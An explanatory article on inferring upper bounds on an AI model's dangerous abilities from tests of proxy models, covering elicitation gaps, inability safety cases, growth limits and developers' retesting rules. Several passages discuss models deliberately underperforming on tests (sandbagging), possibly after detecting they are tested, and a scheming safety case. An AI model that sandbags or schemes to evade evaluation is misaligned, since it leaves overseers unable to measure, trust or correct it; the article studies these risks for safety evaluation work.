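# Bounding an untested AI system's abilities by testing a proxy system

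## What it means to bound one AI system by testing another

Bounding an AI system by proxy means inferring a limit on what it can do from tests of another system. Google DeepMind did this when it released Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026. It had run its full danger tests on the previous version, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which stayed below every ability level monitored under the company's safety policy. The new model's card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), reports no material gain over 3.7 Flash in the areas the policy covers and concludes that 3.8 Flash is unlikely to reach those levels either.

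In this example, Gemini 3.8 Flash is the target system, the model (or model plus tools) whose abilities someone wants to bound without fully testing it. Gemini 3.7 Flash is the proxy system, the one that went through the tests. The conclusion is an upper bound, a level of ability that the target does not exceed if the argument is right. Google DeepMind announced in the same card that 3.8 Flash was better at software engineering, so the bound depends on the company's judgement that the improvement did not carry over to abilities such as breaking into computers.

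### How developers make and test a model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a guess at what comes next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs enormous quantities of writing and code through the model and adjusts the weights to improve the guesses. The resulting model has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The public eventually uses one of these checkpoints, and the developer may have run its tests on a different one.

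A capability test measures whether a model can do something, not whether it will agree to do it. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In red teaming, experts probe the model by hand. In an uplift study, researchers measure whether people do a dangerous task better with the model than without it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, lists more than ten biological and chemical tests for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek's R1. The Claude tests include an uplift trial on acquiring bioweapons, long virology tasks, and a test of evading screening for dangerous synthetic DNA orders.

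Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, the company sets them by identifying the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then working out the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so.

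### Why a test gives a lower bound

A score depends on both the model and the tester. Elicitation means trying to get a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, tools, fine-tuning or repeated attempts. Much of the gain in score can come from a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. With a scaffold, a model that could otherwise only write a program can also run it, read the error message and try again.

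The amount of elicitation needed depends on who might misuse the system. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) accept limited effort if the concern is unsophisticated users, but ask for much more if it is capable attackers. In the most demanding cases, evaluators revise prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning over many rounds, until no spurious failures remain and further work yields little improvement. Even then, a state might train the system on a private database of software vulnerabilities that the evaluators have never seen.

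Suppose a model breaks into a practice server in three of fifty attempts. If the test was sound, the model can do the task, whatever later tests show, and this sets a lower bound on its ability. If it instead fails all fifty times, the task may be beyond it, but it may also have been given a clumsy prompt, lacked a tool that has not been written yet, refused, or underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Failure alone therefore doesn't set an upper bound, because the tester does not know the size of the elicitation gap, the difference between what the test drew out of the model and what the best available methods could.

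Safety decisions still need an upper bound, because showing that a model has *at least* a harmless level of ability doesn't rule out a dangerous one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds among the fundamental limits of current evaluation, along with the inability to forecast future models reliably. Evaluators who claim an upper bound anyway are assuming that the model's true ability exceeds its measured ability by no more than some amount. Goemans and colleagues suggest allowing for this uncertainty with conservative thresholds. For instance, if solving half of a task set would signal danger, and better methods could at most double a model's score, the alarm should go off at a quarter. However, it is hard to establish that better methods could do no more than double the score.

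### The inability argument

Developers have nonetheless released many models because they did poorly on tests of dangerous abilities. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, the informal reasoning is that a model that does badly on a biology quiz can hardly help anyone make a bioweapon. Safety researchers have tried to turn this reasoning into something an outsider could check by borrowing the safety case from other industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The practice began formally in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

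*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) categorises the arguments an AI developer could make in a safety case. The simplest is inability, which means that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The others accept that the system may be able to cause harm and rely on controls, on its trustworthy behaviour, or on the judgment of other AI systems that are already trusted.

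In November 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the Centre for the Governance of AI worked out the inability argument for cyberattacks in a template by Goemans and colleagues. The template starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to the claims that support it. The developer identifies the *easiest* ways the model could help someone do harm, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a serious worry elsewhere. For example, the model might raise a technical person with no security expertise to the level of a security apprentice in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.

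Nobody can try that on a real power grid, so the developer chooses proxy tasks, here capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. The developer also needs to know how people at each skill level score on the same exercises without help. If the model, properly elicited, does not bring the non-expert up to the apprentice's score, the developer concludes that it could not bring the non-expert up to the apprentice's level in a real attack.

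Goemans and colleagues call this move substitution: a claim about one thing is replaced by a claim about a similar thing, and the similarity must be defended separately. Their template substitutes one task for another. A developer who tests a proxy system also substitutes one *model* for another, and has to defend both substitutions. The template does draw on evidence from other models at one point. Goemans and colleagues argue that fine-tuning should expose a sandbagging model unless the model's abilities have jumped suddenly, and that the trend across a model family offers some evidence against a jump. This trend is how task scores, or the pretraining loss (how poorly a model predicts unseen text), change with size or computing power.

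The argument works best for a model that scores far below the threshold. The AI Security Institute advises in its summary, *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, that confidence should fall as scores approach a threshold, because the outcome then depends on small doubts about the tests or the threshold. Developers can no longer use the argument for some abilities. OpenAI judged in November 2026 that both of its GPT-6.2 models meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity (quoted by the commentator Mowshowitz, 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), and it points to safeguards instead. However, the institute expects that a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse will still have to show that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

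### Why developers test a proxy

The first obstacle to testing every system in full, instead of using a proxy, is time. A thorough assessment can take weeks, and Transformer reports that red teaming is slower and more expensive than running benchmarks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than ninety pages long and covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, as well as elicitation and outside testing. New models come out faster than developers can comfortably test them this thoroughly. Google DeepMind's public index, *Model cards*, lists cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash dated 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026, roughly three weeks apart. After complaints about the thin card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would issue a more complete safety report once per model family.

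Companies also use models internally before releasing them, so they have to judge what a model can do before their staff begin to rely on it, when the full results may not be available. Clymer and colleagues count internal deployment among the decisions that a safety case should cover, and give the automation of AI research as an example. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on internal deployment, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had been using both models inside the company.

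A developer sometimes needs to judge the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, for example when deciding whether to start a large training run or how strong its security must be by next spring. Google DeepMind plans its testing schedule around this problem, using what it calls a safety buffer. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains that the company sets an alert threshold below each critical level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the critical level. It also tests again when it detects a significant jump in ability.

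After a model is released, users build scaffolds that the developer never thought of, and some fine-tune the model for their own purposes. Clymer and colleagues therefore require an inability argument to hold for the whole period of use, through any modifications. They concede that a red team will probably not find the best possible scaffold for a task, so the developer must argue either that advances in scaffolding will be small or that it can watch for them and reassess. Watching and reassessing is a weak option if anyone can download the model's weights, because the developer cannot take the model back. The target in that case is the model together with software that nobody has written yet, and the developer can learn about it in advance only by testing a proxy.

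### Four kinds of proxy

A bound is easiest to justify when the proxy is stronger than the target. In December 2025, Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 3 Flash based on the results for Gemini 3 Pro because, according to its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), Flash was the less capable of the two. If Flash is also less capable at the dangerous tasks, Pro's results bound Flash's abilities. Usually, though, the target is the newer or larger system and is stronger than the proxy, so the tester has to argue from the weaker system to the stronger one using one of four kinds of evidence.

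Smaller models are the cheapest proxies. A developer trains a series of them by the same recipe, measures each, and fits a curve, called a scaling law, that relates model size, training data or computing power to the result. Extending the curve predicts the large model's result before the developer trains that model.

An earlier checkpoint is a closer proxy because it comes from the same training run as the target. Developers routinely test checkpoints. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist interprets the Claude 4 system card as saying that Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model and used the results to steer training. But a checkpoint's results may not hold for the target if training continues after the test, a problem that OpenAI's release of o1 raised in 2024. A released model can serve as a similar proxy when the developer builds a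 new version on it, as with Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash.

A weaker model with extra help can stand in for a stronger model without it. Testers might give the weaker model a better scaffold, many more attempts, extra fine-tuning or expert hints. If it still fails at a task, they infer that a somewhat stronger model with ordinary tools would fail too. Testers can use the same method to account for improvements that users will make after release, provided that the help in the test is at least as good as those improvements.

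A series of past models can also serve as the proxy, even for systems that nobody has begun to build. Researchers plot the results of successive models against their release dates or the computing power that went into them, then extrapolate the trend. One common measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task it is predicted to complete successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

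All four rest on assumptions about how steadily ability rises and how closely the target resembles the proxy, and people who work on the problem disagree about when those assumptions are safe. Some think a model that differs only slightly from a fully tested one needs no full retest if lighter checks find no material gain in ability. Others think a developer can bound even the next model by forecasting from the trend and leaving a margin for error. A third group accepts only tests of the system itself because, as a critic quoted by Fortune warned, fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the model they came from.

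## The argument step by step and the assumptions it needs

The argument from a proxy to an upper bound has the same four premises whatever kind of proxy the developer uses:

1. The proxy's real ability exceeds its measured score by no more than a stated elicitation gap.
2. The target stands in a known relation to the proxy. For example, it is smaller, or its developer used at most four times as much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms).
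3. A system in that relation to the proxy exceeds the proxy's real ability by no more than a stated amount.
4. The score, the elicitation gap and that amount add up to less than the capability threshold.

If all four are true, the target is below the threshold. In symbols, let M be the proxy's measured score, and let P and T be the real abilities of the proxy and the target at the task in question. Let e be the elicitation gap, g the most by which the target can exceed the proxy, and L the threshold. Then:

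- P ≤ M + e
- T ≤ P + g
- M + e + g < L
- therefore T < L

The developer takes the proxy's score (M), adds an allowance for what the test missed (e) and another for how much better the target might be (g), and checks that the total is below the danger level (L). How large g has to be depends on the relation between the two systems. For abilities that grow by multiplication, as time horizons do, e and g are factors, and M × e × g must be less than L.

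### The allowance for elicitation

A model's real ability here means what it could do with the best methods available to anyone who might use it while the bound applies. A test gives only a lower bound on this ability, as OpenAI acknowledges in a policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish a test's conditions along with its result, so that outsiders can judge how much ability the test missed.

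A developer can state the allowance in points on a test or in resources. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) used resources. It counted a model as dangerous if the model already had certain abilities or could gain them through extra post-training for less than 1% of the cost of the training run. Testers can try to check this by spending up to that amount on post-training and seeing what the model can do, but they can only use the methods they know about.

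Part of the allowance covers chance. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will still fail 299 times in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out that success rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts without a success, as Kaur calculated in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). By the same arithmetic, ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 attempts. Fifty attempts without a success are weak evidence about an attack that only has to work once.

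### Stronger and weaker proxies

If the proxy is the stronger system, g is zero. Monotonicity is the assumption that a model ranked higher on some measure, such as size or compute, is at least as good at the task in question. It gives T ≤ P, so M + e is also an upper bound for the target. The developer still has to show that the ranking holds for the dangerous task, since a small model trained heavily in security could be better at hacking than a larger one without that training. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers has a version of this idea. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers need not publish certain summaries for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

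If the proxy is the weaker system, monotonicity gives T ≥ P instead, so the target can do whatever the proxy can do, and perhaps much more. Testing the proxy further can't turn this lower bound into an upper bound. To get an upper bound, the developer has to add a growth limit, the assumption that ability rises by no more than a stated amount over a stated step from proxy to target.

Google DeepMind's model cards for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash make similar arguments, since both cite an earlier model that stayed below the critical levels. But 3.8 Flash is stronger than its proxy, so only its argument needs a limit on how much more capable the model is than the proxy. The finding of no material gain provides that limit, though without a number.

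People also confuse monotonicity with smoothness. Monotonicity means that ability never falls from one generation of models to the next, but it can still rise by any amount. If one generation succeeds at a task 5% of the time and the next succeeds 90% of the time, monotonicity holds but the bound fails.

### Putting a number on growth

Anthropic's 2023 policy explicitly limited how much a model could grow between tests. The company committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to have the tests trigger while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the level of concern. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level, which left room for training to continue during the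 evaluation. The scheme depended on the dangerous level really being six times away, and Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that it was not possible to "truly upper-bound" a generative model's abilities. Anthropic has since revised the policy, including in May 2026.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a safety buffer between its alert thresholds and its critical levels, but gives no figure for the growth in ability that the buffer allows for. Without that figure, outsiders cannot check whether the buffer is large enough. The company says it may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress speeds up.

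In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind explains why it expects growth to have a limit. The company assumes that general abilities rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. Thousands of researchers work on many separate problems at once, so a breakthrough on one tends to average out or run into a bottleneck elsewhere. The company's researchers also searched the literature on sudden gains and found only a few tasks on which models had jumped from guessing to more than 90% correct. The two examples they describe came with roughly a tenfold increase in training compute.

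The assumption allows for some surprises, provided they are not too large, frequent or general. A model that suddenly becomes good at one narrow skill will probably still lack others that a real attack requires. Google DeepMind adds that less predictable progress requires a wider safety margin, and that beyond some point the margin would be too wide to be practical for any developer.

This growth limit applies per unit of input, not per month. Google DeepMind makes no assumption about speed in calendar time, because AI systems that do research could multiply the research effort. A model could then go far past the threshold between two tests six months apart without exceeding the limit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a reason to expect some acceleration. A developer's newest model could not help with research before it was built, so the past rate of progress doesn't include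 its help and probably understates the next step. That inference is sound as long as nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, slows the work.

### Representativeness

Every growth limit comes from observing other systems, so applying one to the target requires representativeness, the assumption that a relation observed in the proxies also holds for the target. Kaur compares this to the use of surrogate endpoints in medicine, where measurements such as blood pressure stand in for outcomes such as strokes. A surrogate supports claims about the outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the target population. An AI developer often has no other member of the target population to check, because the target is the first model of its kind.

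A new training method can break the relation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects a radically different method to follow its own scaling law, possibly starting well above the old one, though it considers a large jump unlikely. Some techniques help only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before answering, begins to help only above a certain scale, so a developer who tried it only on small proxies would have concluded that it was useless.

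New tools can change what a model can do without any further training. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a type of software flaw, in a benchmark. With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts. A developer who had used the old scaffold to measure growth between models would have badly underestimated what the next model could do with the new scaffold.

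Different training data can add an ability that the usual measures barely detect. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model trained on genomic data as well as text might spot biological threats that people miss. If the developer estimates effective compute from how well the model predicts ordinary text, the genomic data may barely change the estimate.

Sometimes the proxy lacks the skill entirely, so the tester has no trend to extend. This is more likely with long tasks. Suppose an attack has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes about 3% of attacks, and raising that rate to 95% brings completion to about 60%. A tester who counted only completed attacks would see a sudden jump from near zero, even if the model had improved steadily at every step.

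A model may also underperform on purpose. If the proxy is too weak to do this, tests on it cannot show whether the usual checks would catch a stronger model doing it. If the proxy does underperform on purpose, more testing may not help. Kaur points out that a model might settle on a single strategy once it detects that it is being tested. All the results would then reflect that one choice, which limits the total evidence they can provide, however many there are. Fine-tuning is the usual remedy, but it needs examples of success, and Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody can write examples of an undiscovered attack.

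### A worked example

Suppose a developer has fully tested a model and measured a time horizon of 4 hours, meaning the model is expected to succeed half the time on tasks of that length. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, and the next full test is six months away. The developer needs to know whether any model it builds before then could reach 40 hours.

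The threshold is ten times the measured score, so the elicitation gap multiplied by the growth has to stay below ten. If time horizons double every 4 months, they grow by a factor of about 2.8 in six months, and the limit is about 11 hours. If they double every 2 months, they grow eightfold and the limit is 32 hours, still under the threshold. But if the testers missed a good scaffold and the tested model's real horizon was 16 hours, the elicitation gap is fourfold, and the limit is about 45 hours even with the slower doubling, which is over the threshold.

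| Elicitation gap | Doubling time | Limit after six months | Under 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 11 hours | Yes |
| None | 2 months | 32 hours | Yes |
| Fourfold | 4 months | 45 hours | No |
| Fourfold | 2 months | 128 hours | No |

The two allowances multiply, so a developer can't judge whether they are tolerable by checking each one separately. Delay also raises the limit. If horizons double every two months and the next test slips from six months to nine, the limit goes from 32 hours to about 90, even with perfect elicitation.

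The developer can also work backwards from the threshold to set an alarm level. With a twofold allowance for elicitation and a 4-month doubling time, any model that scores above about 7 hours needs attention now, and the tested model scores below that. With a fourfold allowance, the alarm level drops to about 3.5 hours, which the tested model already exceeds. The developer would estimate the doubling time from the record of past models, which is itself a forecasting problem. The elicitation allowance, which decides the outcome in this example, is harder to estimate.

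Measuring ability by time horizon also assumes that a 50% success rate is the one that matters. A model with an 11-hour horizon will still complete some 40-hour tasks, though fewer than half. If an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success in twenty, a horizon threshold based on succeeding half the time is too high.

### Barnett and Thiergart's demand

The example states all its assumptions, so a reader can argue with it. In real safety plans, many such assumptions are implicit, as Barnett and Thiergart argued in *Declare and Justify* (2024). They reviewed the developers' plans of the time and listed what would have to be true for the conclusions to follow.

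For a model that already exists, Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions: the testers have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, a model that fails the practice tasks would also fail the real ones, and the elicitation was good enough. They think a developer might be able to justify these if the worry is misuse by people. In that case, the testers only need to do better than the attackers, and the testers can have advantages such as a version of the model without safety training. If the worry is an AI system acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart see no way to justify the assumptions at present, because the system might take a route that no human thought of.

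Claims about future models need more assumptions, because nobody can test those models yet. In the plans that Barnett and Thiergart examined, developers look for precursor abilities, easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one, and stop to add safeguards when they find them. This works only if the precursors appear first, and early enough for a scheduled test to detect them. A model will probably be able to write basic programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But Barnett and Thiergart argue that researchers have no good way to establish that one ability must come before another, or to predict how much extra compute separates the two. The dangerous ability might appear between two tests because the gap was smaller than expected, or at the same time as its precursor if some third factor produced both.

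The worked example avoids this difficulty by using a single scale, on which a model with a 40-hour horizon is necessarily past the 7-hour mark, even if it got there in one jump. A precursor and a dangerous ability, however, are different skills, so which appears first is an empirical question.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could keep track of everything that makes models better, including compute, data, model design and training methods, if developers had to report honestly. They are less hopeful about turning those inputs into an accurate forecast. Forecasters could earn trust through a track record, but Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that none existed and warned that there may be few model generations left to build one before models become dangerous.

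They propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justify each one, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. If a developer doesn't list its assumptions, or the experts find the justifications inadequate, development should stop. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold with "very high probability". They would keep the tests even where nobody can justify the assumptions, but would not let a developer use those tests to argue that a system is safe.

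### The reply from engineering

Every engineering safety case, including those for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, rests on assumptions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes that some doubt typically remains even when much of a case has very good support. The people deciding whether to release a system need to know how much doubt there is and where it comes from. On this view, the useful work is finding out how well the evidence supports each assumption in a proxy argument, since containing assumptions is no objection to the argument.

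Goemans and colleagues follow this approach in their template for cyber risk. They mark some claims as assumptions without evidence, such as the claim that weak effort by testers and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons for a model to score below its real ability. They also suggest giving each claim a probability and carrying the probabilities through the argument. If each of the four premises of a proxy argument has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four are true is about 66%.

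The chance that the model is dangerous may be lower than 34%, because a premise can be false while the target remains far below the threshold. This is more likely when the developer has left a large safety margin. Clymer and colleagues recommend measuring that margin by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model cannot do even the easier versions, the developer can be very wrong about elicitation and growth without the conclusion changing.

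The comparison with engineering is also imperfect because traditional safety cases depend on a full list of hazards before operation begins, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out. AI developers can't draw up such a list because they discover new abilities and risks only through testing that resembles real use. An AI safety case therefore has to cover unidentified hazards as well as uncertainty about known ones.

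Both sides want developers to state their assumptions, which the AI Security Institute says makes concrete disagreements easier to find. The two sides disagree about what to do when an assumption has weak support. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development, while Clymer and colleagues would let a large enough margin make up for some of the doubt. Margins seem reasonable when the uncertainty is about a quantity, such as the size of the elicitation gap. They help much less if the argument's structure is wrong, for instance if the dangerous ability does not depend on the precursor at all.

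*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) reports a mistake of that kind in Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the safety case. One premise was that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which Google DeepMind inferred that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. Because Google DeepMind had written this premise down, the reviewers could object to it by citing the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers with no stealth involved.

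The reviewers also questioned the company's assumption that models built before the next regular test will stay below the critical levels. Some of the abilities behind scheming, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, make products more useful, so the company is working to increase abilities that it assumes will grow slowly. The reviewers recommended specifying in a safety case what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The developer in the worked example uses a twofold allowance for elicitation and a 4-month doubling time. It could commit in advance to withdrawing the bound if a new scaffold more than doubled the tested model's horizon, or if horizons doubled faster than every 4 months in interim models.

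## The view that a small step from a tested model needs no full retest

Many new models differ only a little from one that the same developer has already tested. People who hold this view would check such a model quickly for signs of a jump in ability and, if they found none, rely on the earlier tests. They would save the slow, expensive tests for models that may have become much more capable. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how the forum's members do this.

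### The case for lighter checks

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can run a set of automated benchmarks within days. Testing whether a model removes a particular obstacle to building a weapon, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, can take a couple of weeks, or longer if the early results are worrying. Uplift studies of simulated attacks are the most realistic tests, but they use so many resources that the Forum doubts they would be feasible, or even informative, for every model. Google DeepMind released Flash models about every three weeks in the summer of 2026, so a team that ran all of these tests on each one would have had little time for other work.

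Testing too often can also make each test worse. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule in its 2023 policy forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. Anthropic once finished a round three days late, and the company says the delay gave its staff time to improve elicitation. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024. A shorter interval leaves less time for models to improve between tests, but a rushed test may miss more of what the model can do, so the upper bound may be no tighter.

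Like the inability argument, this one is strongest when the tested model scored far below the threshold, because a full retest of a slightly better version would almost certainly lead to the same conclusion. The Forum agrees that the reasoning weakens as models approach a threshold. It also advises developers to err on the side of including more models in the deeper tests, since missing a dangerous ability does more harm than running an unnecessary test.

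### Comparing a new model with a tested one

The Forum calls the quick check a relative capability assessment. The developer runs the new model and one it has already evaluated on the same benchmarks, then compares the scores. Useful benchmarks measure general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, that tend to rise with the dangerous ones. The developer also has to prompt both models the same way, make sure neither has seen the answers in training, and find out whether any low score reflects refusals or deliberate underperformance.

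A developer can use the comparison in two ways to justify releasing the new model. If the new model is less capable than one that was safe to release without safeguards, the developer infers that the new one is safe too. If it is about as capable as a model that needed safeguards, the developer can release it with similar ones. The second argument only carries over the earlier conclusion that the safeguards were good enough for a model of that ability, and does not show that the new model is below any danger level.

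When the new model is better than every model tested so far, the developer has to judge how close it might be to a threshold and how well benchmark scores predict real ability. Many developers also require a fuller assessment after a set amount of improvement or time, however distant the threshold seems.

This kind of comparison can miss a narrow gain. Two models may do equally well on general science questions even though one has become much better at a particular laboratory procedure. The Forum therefore wants subject experts to look at any new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, even in a model that scores lower on the usual benchmarks.

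A finding of "no material gain" on a benchmark is also weak evidence once models answer almost everything correctly. If the tested model scores 97% and the new one 98%, it makes a third fewer mistakes despite the small difference in scores, and the benchmark has no harder questions to show what else the new model can do.

### Fourfold compute or six months

Early company policies defined a small step with a number. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied from May 2025 until a rewrite in February 2026, staff first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. It was if either of these conditions held:

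- On automated tests in the areas of concern, it showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation had accumulated.

A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decided otherwise. If a model met either condition, Anthropic aimed to finish the full assessment within about a month. Anthropic measured post-training improvements by the time elapsed because it had no better way to estimate their effect.

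Other developers chose different multiples. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

If a developer trains a model with twice the compute and methods that use it twice as efficiently, effective compute rises fourfold. Neither change alone would have met Anthropic's trigger. Anthropic's current policy gives a larger example, in which tripling both compute and efficiency makes a ninefold increase. Two such steps make an 81-fold increase.

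A developer cannot directly measure the efficiency of a new method, so Anthropic planned to infer it from the new model's performance. Suppose a trend fitted to the tested model predicts how much better that model would have performed with more training compute. If the new model performs as well as the trend predicts for four times the compute, the multiple is four, whatever produced the improvement. Anthropic called this an open research question, and there is disagreement over whether any single number can rank models by ability.

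The fourfold rule assumes that a model that has advanced less than fourfold since the last full test cannot have gone from safely below a threshold to above it. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold safety buffer that had accompanied the rule since 2023. It said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish a sixfold buffer. It had relied on rough predictions, and thought the risk was minimal while abilities were rising fairly smoothly with scale.

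The fourfold trigger for retesting remained for more than a year after that, but the policy no longer specified how far a model had to be from dangerous abilities. In place of that buffer, Anthropic required informal forecasts of how much further training and elicitation would raise the test results before the next round. If a model was only just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also allow less than a fourfold increase before the retest.

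Another weakness was that Anthropic applied the two triggers separately. A model with 3.9 times the effective compute and five months of post-training improvements could have advanced more in total than either trigger allowed by itself, but it would have met neither, so only the officer's discretion covered that case.

### The rules that replaced the multiples

Anthropic's current policy sets no numerical threshold for when a new model needs its own risk analysis. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly available models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons,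 serious misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions where the stakes are high), and the automation of research.

For a model that it uses only internally, Anthropic compares risk rather than ability. If it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In both cases Anthropic makes the determination itself, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on interpreting the policy. The consequence of the trigger has also changed, from a comprehensive round of tests with listed requirements to a published analysis of the model's risks.

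OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, adopted in April 2025, covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but it covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs) only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Versions made by distilling, fine-tuning or compressing a model that was below the company's High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear, while OpenAI's management makes the final decisions about safeguards and release.

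The word "unexpectedly" excludes updates that improve a great deal as their developers planned. OpenAI's broader rule covers these updates by applying the framework to any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed, but someone still has to notice that chance before the full tests begin.

OpenAI is now revising the framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the rewrite followed signs of a model called Astra nearing the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that threshold. Critical is above High, so the exemption for versions of models below High cannot cover a smaller model distilled from Astra, at least for cyberattacks. OpenAI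 would have to show that the smaller model had lost the ability, or give it adequate safeguards.

Google DeepMind, which runs regular tests and keeps a safety buffer, no longer relies on a stated multiple either. None of the three companies now publishes a figure for how large an improvement must be to count as significant.

### What the law allows

The European Union's code of practice has its own version of the comparison. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to a particular risk. The reference model must normally have completed the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

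- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that add no material risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference between the two, for example in design, tools or safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk.

These conditions are stricter than a rule that allows any increase below fourfold. They mostly describe a target that is no more capable than its proxy, so the argument needs little or no allowance for growth in capability. Under the second condition, the developer still has to judge which gains are minor.

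OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties, applies this provision. Every six months, OpenAI checks whether to update the safety report for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed since the last one, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. When it releases an updated model, it may also run what it calls light-touch evaluations to find out whether the report needs changing.

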